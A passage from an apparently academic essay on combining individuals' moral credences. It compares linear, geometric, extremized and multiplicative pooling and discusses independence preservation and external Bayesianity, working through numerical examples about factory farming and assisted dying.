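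The second explanation depends on why people hold back. A forecaster may say 0.6 because she is thinking of the reports she hasn't read, whereas someone who says 0.6 about assisted dying may have read everything relevant and found the considerations nearly balanced. If a hundred people did the same, the group has no reason to be more confident than 0.6. A survey could distinguish these cases by asking respondents how far their answer might move, in either direction, if they learned everything the other respondents know. If most answer "hardly at all", they aren't holding back.

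Since the main moral arguments are in print, only a small part of most people's evidence is private. Suppose the public arguments take Eva and Farid from 0.5 to 0.75, and each then has an independent private experience that multiplies the odds by 4/3 and takes them to 0.8. Counting the public arguments once gives a pooled credence of 0.84, while counting them twice gives 0.94. Mistakes about private evidence can matter a lot in a large group. A hundred people with independent experiences of the same strength would bring the odds to about nine trillion to one, which is more confidence than any moral survey could justify. This result depends mainly on the assumption of independence, which is doubtful because people usually interpret their experiences using ideas they share with others.

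Nobody can fit a factor to moral claims the way Satopää and colleagues did, because moral questions never resolve. Using their range in ethics would assume that people's moral evidence overlaps as much as forecasters' knowledge of geopolitics does, and there is no reason to expect that. A group could instead run an experiment to estimate how much private information its members hold. Members state their credences, exchange reasons in writing without revealing verdicts, and state their credences again. If the average log-odds end up 1.3 times as far from the shared starting point as they were before the exchange, a factor of about 1.3 seems reasonable for similar groups that cannot exchange reasons. Skilful rhetoric or repetition may cause some of the movement, and a control group that exchanges only arguments everybody already knows would show how much.

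When people are very confident, the factor may need to be below 1. In the research on overconfidence cited at the beginning, people who claimed 98 per cent certainty were right about 70 per cent of the time. Turning 0.98 into 0.70 requires multiplying the log-odds by about 0.22. If moral credences are equally overconfident, then under the correlated log-odds model the factor for a large group exceeds 1 only if the correlation between its members is below 0.22. A correlation that low seems unlikely among people who grew up in the same society, given how many people in past societies were wrong together about slavery.

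Extremizing can also leave a minority with almost no influence. In the example of the hundred people and the insects, the geometric pool was about 0.0016. Extremizing by a factor of 2 lowers it to about one in 400,000. If the group maximises expected choiceworthiness, this divides the weight it gives to insects by more than 600, although nobody has offered new evidence about them.

An extremized credence is also hard to defend as a compromise, since 0.94 can't be a fair middle between Eva and Farid if both hold 0.8. Pettigrew's accuracy argument counts against 0.94 too if we take their credences as given, because each then expects 0.8 to be more accurate. But if each regards the other's 0.8 as independent evidence, both should raise their credences to 0.94, and the average is then 0.94 as well. If they refuse to revise, each is denying that the other's opinion is independent evidence, and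 the group shouldn't treat it as independent evidence either.

### People who know something others don't

The best case for going beyond the average arises when some people have learned something from their own lives that the rest of the group hasn't. Suppose a hospital asks a panel of a hundred people whether it wrongs patients by making them repeatedly prove that they are in pain. Based on the public arguments alone, every member would have a credence of 0.4 that it does. But one member has an illness that doctors dismissed for years, another lives in poverty and has had to justify every payment to a benefits office, and a third has met with disbelief because of her race. Their experience moves each of them to 0.7, which multiplies the odds by 3.5.

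The linear and geometric pools are both 0.41. Extremizing the geometric pool by a factor of 2 lowers it to 0.32, because the average is below 0.5. Multiplicative pooling with a prior of 0.4 gives 0.97. The other ninety-seven members have not moved from the shared starting point, so they have no private evidence and leave the odds unchanged. This case therefore supports multiplicative pooling, and extremizing the average by a uniform factor would make the result worse.

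The three may not be able to explain themselves to the others because, as Dietrich notes, personal experience can be too complex to put into words in the time available. Before the term "sexual harassment" existed, a woman who suffered it would have struggled to tell a committee exactly what was wrong, but she could have said how sure she was that something was wrong.

For the 0.97 to be right, the experiences must have changed the three people's minds. People remember such changes poorly, so researchers would do better to interview patients soon after a diagnosis and again a few years later, and to compare them with similar people who stayed healthy. The panel must also include people with the same kinds of experience who drew the opposite conclusion, whom a hospital would miss if it recruited only patients who had complained. If the panel adds three members who went through repeated checks,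 found them reasonable and moved from 0.4 to 0.2, the pooled credence falls from 0.97 to 0.60.

The experiences must also be separate. If the same campaign taught all three members to see their treatment as an injustice, part of their evidence is the campaign's argument, and the group should count that part only once. If the argument is all of their evidence, the pooled credence is 0.7.

It is hardest to show that the experience is evidence about right and wrong. Someone who suffers under a rule has an interest in ending it and may condemn it for that reason. One test is whether she also condemns similar rules that burden only other people. She may also know better than the rest how humiliating the checks are, and can at least partly convey this. In that case, the panel should hear her testimony before anyone states a final credence. If the other ninety-seven move to 0.7 as a result, they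 have taken her experience into account, and multiplying their credences together would count it ninety-eight times.

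## Checking for false correlations between moral questions

Ana has credence 0.8 and Ben 0.2 in each of two claims: A, that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong, and B, that assisted dying on request is permissible. Both treat the claims as independent, but linear pooling makes them correlated. With equal weights, the group's credence in "A and B" is 0.34 instead of the 0.25 that independence would require. If the group became certain of B, its credence in A would rise from 0.5 to 0.34 / 0.5 = 0.68, although Ana's would stay at 0.8 and Ben's at 0.2.

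Nobody is likely to become certain of B, but weaker evidence has the same effect on a smaller scale. If a new argument doubles the group's odds on B, the group's credence in B rises to 0.67 and its credence in A to 0.56. An essay about dying patients would make the canteen slightly more reluctant to serve chicken, although no member thinks the essay has any bearing on chickens. Seidenfeld (2012), in *Extending Bayesian Theory to Cooperative Groups*, uses a case of this kind to show that pooling and updating do not commute.

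A rule satisfies independence preservation if two claims that every respondent treats as unrelated remain unrelated in the pool. (Eventwise independence, despite its name, is about something else, namely which credences may influence the result.)

### When linear pooling links two questions

Let Ana's weight be w and Ben's 1 − w. Write a₁ and b₁ for her credences in A and B, and a₂ and b₂ for his. The pooled credence in "A and B" minus the product of the two pooled credences is

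w a₁b₁ + (1 − w) a₂b₂ − (w a₁ + (1 − w) a₂)(w b₁ + (1 − w) b₂) = w(1 − w)(a₁ − a₂)(b₁ − b₂).

For Ana and Ben, this gap is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.09, the difference between 0.34 and 0.25. The gap is zero only if one of them has all the weight, or if they agree about A or about B. Elkin and Pettigrew trace this theorem to Laddaga's 1977 paper and Lehrer and Wagner's 1983 reply.

The gap is small when the disagreements are small. In an example from Pennock and Wellman, one person gives two unrelated events 0.5 each and another gives them 0.8 and 0.6. The linear pool gives 0.365 to both events happening, and the product of the pooled credences is 0.3575. The gap can also be negative. Clara has credence 0.9 that assisted dying is permissible and 0.1 that testing drugs on monkeys is permissible, and David has the reverse. Their equal-weights pool gives 0.5 to each claim but only 0.09 to both,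 so learning that assisted dying is permissible would lower the group's credence in the permissibility of testing on monkeys from 0.5 to 0.18.

With more than two respondents, the gap is the weighted covariance of their credences, which is positive if people who are confident of A also tend to be confident of B. Suppose two more people join Ana and Ben, one with credences of 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B, and the other with 0.2 and 0.8. All four treat the claims as unrelated, and their linear pool gives exactly 0.25 to "A and B", so the gap disappears even though they disagree as much as before. False correlations therefore arise mainly where people's opinions on different moral questions tend to go together, as they do when people take their views from a church or a political party.

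To check for false correlations between two moral claims, an analyst can first ask respondents whether becoming certain of one claim would change their credence in the other. If nearly all say no, the analyst can then compare the pooled credence that both claims are true with the product of the pooled credences in each claim.

### How geometric pooling keeps them apart

Geometric pooling over the four worlds passes this check. The geometric mean of Ana's and Ben's credences is √(0.64 × 0.04) = 0.16 for the first world, √(0.16 × 0.16) = 0.16 for the second, and 0.16 for each of the other two. Rescaling turns each into 0.25, so the claims remain unrelated.

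This isn't a coincidence of equal weights. If respondent i treats two questions as unrelated, her credence in a world that combines answer x to the first question with answer y to the second is Pᵢ(x) × Pᵢ(y). Raising it to the power of her weight and multiplying over all respondents gives

G(x, y) = G(x) × G(y),

where G(x) is the geometric mean of the credences in x alone, and G(y) that of the credences in y. The sum of G(x, y) over all the worlds is the sum of G(x) times the sum of G(y), so the rescaled credences also factor into one part for each question. The proof works for any weights, any number of questions, and questions with more than two answers. It doesn't need the weights to sum to 1, so extremizing the pool over the worlds keeps the questions unrelated too. Multiplicative pooling does so if the shared prior also treats them as unrelated.

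Keeping the claims unrelated can lead a group to do what none of its members thinks best. The geometric pool gives 0.25 to each of Clara and David's four worlds, so the hospital's credence that both claims are correct is 0.25, although Clara and David each hold 0.09. Suppose the trial on monkeys has a choiceworthiness of 10 if both claims are correct and −2 otherwise, and not running it has a choiceworthiness of 0. The hospital would expect 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 2 = 1 and run the trial, but Clara and David each expect −0.92. One can reply that their agreement on 0.09 is spurious unanimity, but anyone who pools this way must still accept that the hospital will run a trial that both of them think it shouldn't.

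### A third question can bring the link back

The proof assumes that the worlds cover only the unrelated questions. Suppose Idris and Julia each give A and B a credence of 0.5 and treat them as unrelated. The questionnaire also asks whether a hospital may test a drug for assisted dying on pigs. Both are sure that it may not if assisted dying is wrong, and that it may if assisted dying is permissible and factory farming is not wrong. These shared certainties leave five possible worlds. Idris and Julia disagree only about the case in which A and B are both correct. In that case, Idris has a credence of 0.8 that the test is permissible, because its purpose is medical, and Julia has a credence of 0.2.

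| Moral world | Idris | Julia | Geometric mean | Geometric pool | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: A and B correct, test permissible | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.105 | 0.125 |
| 2: A and B correct, test wrong | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.105 | 0.125 |
| 3: only A correct | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.263 | 0.25 |
| 4: only B correct | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.263 | 0.25 |
| 5: neither correct | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.263 | 0.25 |

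Claim A holds in worlds 1 to 3 and claim B in worlds 1, 2 and 4. The geometric pool gives each claim 0.474 and both together 0.211, less than the 0.474 × 0.474 = 0.224 expected if they were unrelated. Becoming certain of B would therefore lower the pooled credence in A to 0.444. If Idris gave the test 0.98 and Julia 0.02, the pooled credence in A would be 0.39, and certainty of B would lower it to 0.22. This happens because disagreement about the pigs shrinks the geometric means of their credences in worlds 1 and 2, where both claims hold. The same effect puts finely divided theories at a disadvantage. The linear pool keeps A and B unrelated here, since Idris and Julia agree about both.

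In *Further evidence against independence preservation in expert judgement synthesis*, Genest and Wagner (1987) proved that within a certain class of pooling rules, only dictatorial ones preserve all unanimous independencies. As Pennock and Wellman state the theorem, it covers rules that score each world using only the respondents' credences in that world and then rescale the scores, and it holds when there are five or more worlds.

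The table helps to explain why. Call the scores of the five worlds s₁ to s₅. The pool treats A and B as unrelated exactly when

(s₁ + s₂) × s₅ = s₃ × s₄.

Now suppose Idris changes his mind about the pigs and gives worlds 1 and 2 a credence of 0.125 each. His opinions about A and B stay the same, and so do the scores of worlds 3, 4 and 5, so the equation requires s₁ + s₂ to stay the same too. The total score of two worlds must therefore depend only on each person's total credence in them. As in the proof for linear pooling, it follows that the scores are weighted sums of the credences, perhaps plus a constant. Such rules link questions on which people disagree, and a further step of the proof rules out all of them except dictatorships. With four worlds, no part of the table is split between two worlds, so the proof does not rule out geometric pooling.

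One objection is that the theorem demands too much. For someone who trusts a fair die, "the number is even" and "the number is at most two" are independent, because 1/6 is 1/2 times 1/3, but hardly anyone has an opinion about how they relate. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* grants that a pooling method can lose independencies that are merely numerical artifacts without being at fault. Pennock and Wellman therefore consider a weaker requirement, which covers only the questions actually asked. One rule that satisfies it ignores all the respondents and spreads credence evenly over the worlds. When they also require unanimity preservation, only dictatorial rules remain, as before. This is unsurprising, because A and B in the example are themselves questions on the list.

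### Is the link a mistake?

Elkin and Pettigrew give a betting argument against false correlations, which they credit to Henry Kyburg and Michael Pittarelli. In their example, two people pool their credences about a coin toss and the weather, and a bookie takes $52.50 from them whatever happens. The same kind of bet works against Ana and Ben. Suppose the group sells four tickets, one for each moral world, that pay £100 if that world is the right one, with an infallible judge to settle the bets. Because the group still regards A and B as unrelated, it considers £25 a fair price for each ticket. Because it has pooled linearly, it also considers £34 fair for each of the "both correct" and "neither correct" tickets, and £16 for each of the other two. The bookie buys the "both correct" and "neither correct" tickets at £25 each and the other two at £16 each. He pays £82 in total and is certain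 to collect £100.

But the group loses only because it accepts two prices for the same ticket. If it sticks to the linear pool, the four prices add up to £100 and the bookie gains nothing. The argument proves that the group must give up either Ana and Ben's linear pool or their belief that the claims are unrelated, but it doesn't settle which.

Kyburg and Pittarelli's version, in *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*, concerns long-run losses, and they accept that averaged credences are coherent. An agent knows that a coin's chance of heads is between 0.1 and 0.5 and that its tosses are independent. She averages the credences that fit the two extremes, so her credence in two heads in a row is 0.13. But her credence in heads on a single toss is 0.3, and 0.3 × 0.3 is only 0.09. An opponent sells her a ticket for $13 that pays $100 on two heads. He also buys a ticket from her for $25.50 that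 pays $150 on heads followed by tails. She considers both prices fair, but if the chance of heads is 0.3, he gains an average of $10 each time they repeat the bets.

His expected profit is zero if the chance is 0.1 or 0.5, and positive if it is anywhere in between. The agent therefore loses on average only if neither of the opinions she averaged is correct. Similarly, it makes sense for the group to link factory farming to assisted dying if it thinks that either Ana or Ben has read the moral arguments correctly but doesn't know which, whereas it has no reason to do so if it thinks the best reading lies somewhere between theirs.

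On the second view, the lottery reading, the weights depend on who seems the better judge. Ana gave B four times the credence that Ben did, so learning that B is correct should raise her weight from 0.5 to 0.8. The pooled credence in A then becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, which matches the linear pool's figure. Elkin and Pettigrew prove Howard Raiffa's 1968 theorem that, in general, each person's new weight must be proportional to their old weight times their credence in what the group has learned. They accept that Lehrer and Wagner may be right to call the correlation benign in purely epistemic terms, but they still object to it for groups that have to act.

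The better-judge reply is sound up to a point, but it assumes that whoever is right about assisted dying is also right about animals. The formula gives the same 0.68 for the same credences whatever the claims are about, even if B is a claim about keeping promises to the dead. A group might instead think there is an even chance that good judgement carries over completely between topics and an even chance that it doesn't carry over at all. Its credence in "A and B" would then be halfway between 0.34 and 0.25, at 0.295, and becoming certain of B would raise its credence in A to 0.59. In a large survey, where the correlation may come from party loyalty, the reply implies that one party is probably right about everything, which few people would accept on reflection.

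### Pooling the principles first

Some moral questions really are related, and a good method should keep those links. Suppose Ana and Ben disagree about claims A and B only because they disagree about one principle, that preventing suffering matters more than almost anything else. They agree that A and B each have a probability of 0.9 if the principle is correct and 0.1 if it isn't, and that nothing else connects the two claims. Ana's credence in the principle is 0.875 and Ben's is 0.125, so, as before, her credence in each claim is 0.8 and his is 0.2.

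With equal weights, the group's credence in the principle is 0.5 under both linear and geometric pooling. Its credence in "A and B" is then 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.41, and becoming certain of B would raise its credence in A from 0.5 to 0.82. This correlation is real, and Ana and Ben each accept it. When Ana takes the principle into account, her credence in "A and B" is 0.71 instead of 0.64. If the questionnaire leaves out the principle and asks only about the four combinations of A and B, geometric pooling gives "A and B" 0.38, whereas linear pooling still gives it 0.41. Linear pooling produces correct correlations when people disagree about one principle and agree on what follows from it, but false ones when they disagree about several unrelated matters at once.

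That supports the earlier proposal to pool basic claims before derivative ones, which Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*, call the premise-based approach. In their example, a group pools its probabilities for rain and for heat, then works out the probability of "rain and heat" from these two figures and an estimate of how strongly they are correlated. If Ana and Ben treat A and B as the premises and keep their view that the claims are unrelated, they get 0.25 for both being true. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, they get 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.42, where linear pooling over the worlds gave 0.49. Genest and Wagner's theorem does not apply to this approach because the result for a combined world no longer depends only on people's credences in that world.

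Dietrich and List argue that a person's beliefs about the premises usually shape their other beliefs, not the other way round, so the other beliefs add nothing relevant. They also appeal to Philip Pettit's idea of a group that reasons collectively from premises to conclusions. Their result that the group must pool the premises linearly assumes certain logical connections between the premises, and it requires the group to use the same weights for every premise. When people give only yes-or-no judgements, analogous conditions lead to dictatorship, which is a further reason to ask for credences.

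Dietrich and List mention a grammatical test for identifying the premises. A claim is basic if a natural language can express it without joining other sentences with words such as "or". "It will rain or snow" fails the test, while "CO₂ emissions cause global warming" passes because its truth isn't fixed by whether there are emissions and whether there is warming. The test doesn't help much in ethics, since "eating factory-farmed meat is wrong" is as simple a sentence as any principle about suffering. Dietrich and List also define a premise as any claim whose pooled credence ought to depend only on people's credences in that claim, but they admit that this doesn't show which claims those are.

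### Pooling the links separately

Another remedy is for the group to decide which claims bear on which before pooling credences within that structure. Richard Bradley, Dietrich and List explored this approach for causal judgements in 2014. *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017) reviews the research on asking people about dependence.

When respondents think that two claims are somewhat related, the group needs a measure of the relation that it can pool. Dietrich and List mention the correlation coefficient, which is familiar, but averaging it can produce a correlation that the average credences don't allow. Suppose one respondent gives two claims 0.5 each and is certain that they are either both true or both false, so the correlation is 1. Another gives them 0.5 and 0.9, with the highest correlation those credences allow, 1/3. The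 average correlation is 0.667, but the average credences are 0.5 and 0.7, which allow at most 0.655.

The odds ratio avoids this. It is the credence that both claims are correct times the credence that neither is, divided by the product of the credence that only the first is correct and the credence that only the second is. It equals 1 when the claims are unrelated, and it can take any positive value whatever the credences in the two claims, as long as both are strictly between 0 and 1. It is 1 for Ana and for Ben, but 4.5 for their linear pool. Geometric pooling over the four worlds gives the weighted geometric mean of the respondents' odds ratios, so if the claims are unrelated for every respondent, they stay unrelated in the pool.

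When people's credences are pooled within a structure of dependent claims, the result can change with the order of the claims. Pennock and Wellman describe two people who regard one claim as depending on another. The first person gives the first claim a credence of 0.2, and gives the second 0.4 if the first is correct and 0.6 if it isn't. The other person's numbers are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3. Averaging each number separately gives the second claim a credence of 0.525. If the two people state the same opinions in the reverse order, starting with the second claim, its average is 0.63. Pennock and Wellman prove that no non-dictatorial rule that preserves unanimity can pool each conditional credence separately without this problem. A causal model has a natural order because causes come before their effects, but in ethics people disagree about the order, as they do about which claims are basic.

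Geometric pooling over whole worlds gives the same answer in either order. Pennock and Wellman show that if every respondent treats two claims as unrelated once the answers to all the other questions are settled, the pool does too. In the example with the principle about suffering, A and B therefore remain linked only through the principle. But when respondents disagree about which claims are linked, the pool can contain every link that any of them accepts. In a survey of a thousand people, someone will surely link almost any given pair of moral claims, so the pool can link almost every pair.

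Pennock and Wellman report a suggestion by Matzkevich and Abramson that claims should count as unrelated if enough respondents think so, even if not all do. This threshold stops one eccentric respondent from linking everything, but it may remove a link that only a few people have noticed. Before applying it, the organisers should ask the respondents who see a link what connects the claims. If they name a principle the others had not considered, the organisers can add it to the questionnaire and ask everyone for a credence in it.

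## Updating the pool on new moral arguments

After pooling its credences, a group may hear a new argument. It can ask its members for revised credences and pool those, or it can revise the pooled credence directly. Asking a thousand people again is expensive, and it is impossible if nobody kept their names. With linear pooling, the two procedures usually give different answers.

### How a thought experiment can be evidence

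Imagine a canteen worker offers a diner a factory-farmed chicken sandwich that would otherwise go in the bin. No farm will raise or kill another bird because he eats it. A researcher puts this case to thirty people who have thought carefully about animals, and nearly all of them say the diner does nothing wrong.

Their verdict is evidence about claim A, that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong, if its probability depends on whether A is true. If A is true, one would expect more of the thirty to find something wrong with the eating itself. If the only wrong lies in paying for the farming, A is false and the verdict is unsurprising. Suppose Ana and Ben both give the verdict a probability of 0.15 if A is true and 0.6 if it is false. The verdict is then four times as likely if A is false, so they divide their odds on A by 4. Ana and Ben have to assume, as Hana did, that careful people's moral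 reactions have some connection with the truth.

This account fits awkwardly into Bayesian theory, in which people learn facts, because a thought experiment can be worked out without learning any new empirical facts. An ideal Bayesian reasoner, who is certain of every logical truth and sees everything that follows from her beliefs, would already have considered the sandwich example. Philosophers of science face a similar puzzle, the problem of old evidence. If someone already knows a fact, as Ana has always known that canteens throw food away, updating on it by Bayes' rule cannot change her credences, yet she may suddenly see that it bears on a theory.

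One solution is to treat the reaction of the thirty people as the evidence, since nobody could have deduced it. But people often change their minds because they see the point of a case, whatever others think of it. Another solution adapts a rule that Hartry Field proposed in 1978 for sensory experience, on which an experience multiplies the odds on a claim by a fixed number that expresses its strength. In *Jeffrey Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025) suggest reading this number as the odds that the experience alone would support for someone with no prior opinion. Ana could likewise ask what credence in A the sandwich case alone would lead her to have. If the answer is 0.2, the case divides her odds on A by 4. She needs no probability for hearing the argument, but she must be able to separate its effect from her other views. She must also count it only once, or rereading it every morning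 would eventually make her nearly certain that A is false.

### Why the order matters for one rule and not the other

The table shows what the verdict does to Ana's 0.8 and Ben's 0.2 with equal weights.

| | Ana | Ben | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the verdict | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Each updates, then the group pools | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| The group pools, then updates the pool | | | 0.20 | 0.20 |

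External Bayesianity requires the last two rows to agree for any profile and any evidence that everyone shares. Dietrich and List defend it by pointing out that otherwise the timing of information can influence the group's opinion. For example, an opponent of factory farming who knows that the canteen pools linearly would want the sandwich case published before the poll. Elkin and Pettigrew add that outsiders may need to attribute one opinion to a group, for instance to decide whether a company's board is liable because it thought an injury too likely. If the canteen has promised to stop serving chicken whenever its credence in A exceeds 0.25, the order of pooling and updating determines whether it has to stop.

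Geometric pooling satisfies the requirement because its weights sum to 1. Let L(x) be the likelihood of the evidence in world x. Updating multiplies each respondent's credence in x by L(x), apart from rescaling, so the geometric mean becomes

(P₁(x)L(x))^w₁ × … × (Pₙ(x)L(x))^wₙ = G(x) × L(x)^(w₁ + … + wₙ) = G(x) × L(x).

Pooling first and then updating also gives G(x) × L(x), so both orders produce the same credences after rescaling. On a yes-or-no claim, the verdict lowers everyone's log-odds by 1.39, so it lowers their average by the same amount.

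Dietrich and List note that some other rules also pass, because the weights may depend on people's credences as long as shared evidence cannot change the weights. A group could therefore give less weight to people whose log-odds are far from everyone else's and still get the same result whether it pools or updates first. Ana's and Ben's log-odds, for example, stay 2.77 apart after the verdict. The order would matter if the group measured distance in probabilities, since the verdict narrows the gap between Ana and Ben from 0.6 to 0.44.

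For linear pooling, let e₁ and e₂ be Ana's and Ben's credences that the evidence will turn up, x₁ and x₂ their credences in A once it has, and w and 1 − w their weights. The result of pooling first minus the result of updating first is

w(1 − w)(e₁ − e₂)(x₁ − x₂) / (we₁ + (1 − w)e₂).

Before the verdict, Ana's credence that it would occur was 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.24, and Ben's was 0.51. The formula gives −0.08, the difference between 0.20 and 0.28. The difference is zero only if one person has all the weight, both gave the evidence the same probability, or both hold the same credence in A afterwards. Elkin and Pettigrew attribute this theorem to Madansky. People can easily differ on both the probability of the evidence and their later credence in A, so the only linear rules that satisfy external Bayesianity for every profile are dictatorial ones, which give one person all the weight.

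### Evidence that everyone found equally likely

When everyone gave the evidence the same probability in advance, it therefore doesn't matter whether the group averages before or after updating. Yang (2024) argues in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* that the order should matter in other cases, and requires the two procedures to agree only when the experts assign the same probability to each possibility that the news rules out. Linear pooling satisfies this weaker requirement. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2025) show in *Consensus in Motion* that the order also doesn't matter for linear pooling when news arrives in stages, provided that the group learns only about a set of claims, its "common ground", on which all members start with the same credences. Learning one of these claims leaves everyone in agreement about the rest, so the order doesn't matter for the next piece of news either.

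In their example, three people all give 0.7 to the claim that an ageing population is straining health care and pensions, and 0.4 to the claim that tax revenue can cover the cost. They give 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 to the claim that new policies to attract skilled immigrants are necessary, an average of 0.57. If the group learns that ageing is straining the system, this average rises to 0.67, and if it then learns that tax revenue is sufficient, the average falls to 0.56. The group gets these figures whether it pools its credences before or after learning.

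Ana and Ben disagree about A, so they can't assign the same probability to evidence like the sandwich verdict. They agree on its likelihoods, so each one's probability for the verdict is 0.6 − 0.45p, where p is that person's credence in A. The result is more useful for factual discoveries with moral consequences. If everybody is 70 per cent sure that chickens feel pain much as dogs do, the canteen can average its members' credences in A now and update the average when a biologist confirms that they do.

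### Should losing an argument cost someone weight?

Raiffa's theorem, which the last section used for certainty about assisted dying, also lets a group keep linear pooling and get the same answer in either order, provided that it rescales the weights. The pooled credence updated by Bayes' rule is

(we₁x₁ + (1 − w)e₂x₂) / (we₁ + (1 − w)e₂),

which is a weighted average of x₁ and x₂ with weights proportional to we₁ and (1 − w)e₂. Ana's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.24/0.75 = 0.32 and Ben's rises to 0.68. The average of their updated credences is now 0.32 × 0.5 + 0.68 × 0.06 = 0.20, the same as if the group had pooled first.

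Elkin and Pettigrew think this shift can be right. In their example, Daniel and Fang are equally good judges of horses, but Daniel was nearly sure that the horse Sugar won yesterday's race, while Fang doubted it. When the newspaper reports that Sugar won, Daniel deserves more weight in predicting today's race, because his record is now better. Yang's example is more extreme. Alice is 90 per cent sure that there will be no disease outbreak and gives the other 10 per cent to a mild one, while Bob is certain of a severe one. When an outbreak occurs, Alice becomes certain that it is mild. An observer who sees only their new opinions would take both equally seriously, but one who remembers Alice's forecast would trust her less. Raiffa's formula lowers her weight from 0.5 to 0.09.

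The shift in weights is more doubtful in ethics. Ana and Ben agreed on the likelihoods, so Ben gave the verdict a higher probability only because his credence in A was lower. His better forecast therefore shows no skill in moral judgement beyond what the verdict already shows about A. The shift does little harm for claim A alone, because Ana's weight never falls below 0.2, her original credence that A is false, however many equally strong arguments against A turn up. It is hard to justify on other questions. If Ben's weight also rises to 0.68 on claim B, a verdict about a sandwich lowers the group's credence that assisted dying is permissible from 0.5 to 0.39. Restricting the new weights to claim A creates another problem, since using different weights for different claims can produce credences that break the laws of probability.

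The shift is also unfair if equal weights express people's equal standing in a compromise. Ana listened to the argument and lowered her credence from 0.8 to 0.5, and the group would respond by giving her less say. A survey that only reports opinion has no reason to replace 0.28 with 0.20, since 0.28 is its respondents' average credence after the verdict. The order of pooling and updating matters much more for a group that has to reason and act as a single agent over time. Dietrich, in *A theory of Bayesian groups*, calls the failure "a death penalty for the averaging rule" for anyone who accepts the Bayesian framework. Such a group could adopt Raiffa's weights if it regards them as credences about who is the better judge. If it wants to keep the weights fixed, geometric pooling is the better choice.

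### When people disagree about an argument's force

People rarely agree on how strong a moral argument is. Suppose Ana still finds the verdict four times as likely if A is false, but Ben thinks that people hate waste and would have excused the diner either way. He gives the verdict a probability of 0.6 whether A is true or false, so his credence in A stays at 0.2. Ana's falls to 0.5, and their geometric pool falls from 0.5 to 0.33. The group's odds on A have halved, as they would have if both Ana and Ben thought the verdict was twice as likely if A is false.

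External Bayesianity does not cover this case because it assumes that all members share one likelihood. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) proposes a broader condition, generalized Bayesianity. For any likelihoods the members hold, there must be a single fused likelihood that the group can use to update its pool, and the result must match the pool of the members' updated credences, whatever credences they started with. Geometric pooling satisfies this condition, and its fused likelihood is the weighted geometric mean of the members' likelihoods. For Ana and Ben the fused ratio is √(4 × 1) = 2. Linear pooling fails the condition because the size of its update depends on the members' starting credences. If Ana starts at 0.8 and Ben at 0.2, the linear pool moves as if the verdict were 1.9 to 1 against A. If Ana starts at 0.2 and Ben at 0.8, with the same disagreement about the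 verdict, it moves as if the verdict were 1.3 to 1 against A.

The 2 to 1 figure is a compromise about an argument's strength, and it can be a bad one. If Ben failed to understand the case, someone should explain it to him, because his "neutral" is not a considered judgement. If his point about waste is sound, Ana should hear it, and she may decide the verdict is weaker evidence than she thought. The geometric pool also gives each person the same weight in judging the argument as in judging the claim. A canteen that trusts Ana more on arguments might give her a weight of 0.75 and count the verdict as 2.8 to 1, but the result would then differ from pooling the revised credences with equal weights.

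Disagreement about the force of arguments can also drive people apart without changing the pool. Suppose Ana's credence in A is 0.8 and Ben's is 0.2, and they hear one argument for A and one against it. Ana thinks the first favours A by 4 to 1 and the second is neutral, while Ben thinks the first is neutral and the second counts against A by 4 to 1. Ana ends at 0.94 and Ben at 0.06, but the pool stays at 0.5 under either rule. A group that updates only its pooled credence would not notice that its members had moved further apart.

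The usual axiom covers such cases if the group also pools credences about the thirty people's verdict before anyone knows it. There are then four worlds, one for each combination of an answer about A and a possible verdict. Learning the verdict rules out two of them, and the geometric pool gives A a credence of 0.33 whether the group pools before or after updating. But before anyone hears the verdict, the geometric pool now gives A 0.47 instead of 0.50, because Ana and Ben disagree about the verdict as well as about A. As in the example of the pigs, adding one question changes the pooled credence on another question.

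Raiffa's weights also have an odd effect here, because Ben's weight depends on how well he predicts panels even though he thinks the verdict has no bearing on A. He gave the verdict a probability of 0.6 whether or not A is true, so his weight rises to 0.71 and the linear pool gives A 0.29. Had he thought such agreement among thirty people very unlikely, and given it 0.06 either way, his weight would fall to 0.2 and the pool would give A 0.44, though his moral opinion would be the same.

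### Facts learned with certainty and graded evidence

A fact learned with certainty has a likelihood of 1 in some worlds and 0 in the others. For example, a proof that two moral claims contradict each other eliminates every world in which both are correct. A thought experiment usually provides graded evidence, which makes some worlds less probable without ruling any out.

The difference matters for rules that multiply credences. If the weights sum to s, updating everyone before pooling multiplies the product for each world by L(x)^s, while updating the pool multiplies it by L(x). These are equal for a fact learned with certainty, because L(x) is then 0 or 1 and raising either to a positive power leaves it unchanged. Elkin and Pettigrew define external Bayesianity only for such facts, so they can say that all multiplicative rules satisfy it. With graded evidence, the rules violate it unless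 s = 1. In multiplicative pooling, which multiplies odds and corrects for a shared prior, Ana and Ben each have a weight of 1. If their prior was 0.5, they pool to 0.5 before the verdict, and updating the pool gives 0.20. If they update first, their odds are 1 and 1/16, and the product corresponds to a credence of 0.06, because the group has counted the verdict twice. *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) proposes a product rule for combining two sources and acknowledges that this rule fails external Bayesianity for the same reason.

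The group can fix this by updating the shared prior too. The verdict lowers the prior odds from 1 to 1/4, and dividing 1/16 by 1/4 gives odds of 1/4, which is the expected credence of 0.20. A group that pools multiplicatively should therefore include every public argument in its shared prior and leave only private evidence in the individual credences.

Counting twice would be right if Ana and Ben had learned different things. Suppose only Ana heard of the sandwich verdict, and Ben heard a separate, equally strong argument against A. Their credences in A would again be 0.5 and 0.06, but the group would have two arguments and should divide its odds on A by 16. Dietrich and List conclude that external Bayesianity is plausible only for shared information. *Joining and splitting models with Markov melding* (2016) makes the same point about combining statistical models that rest on distinct data.

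### Six kinds of Bayesian group

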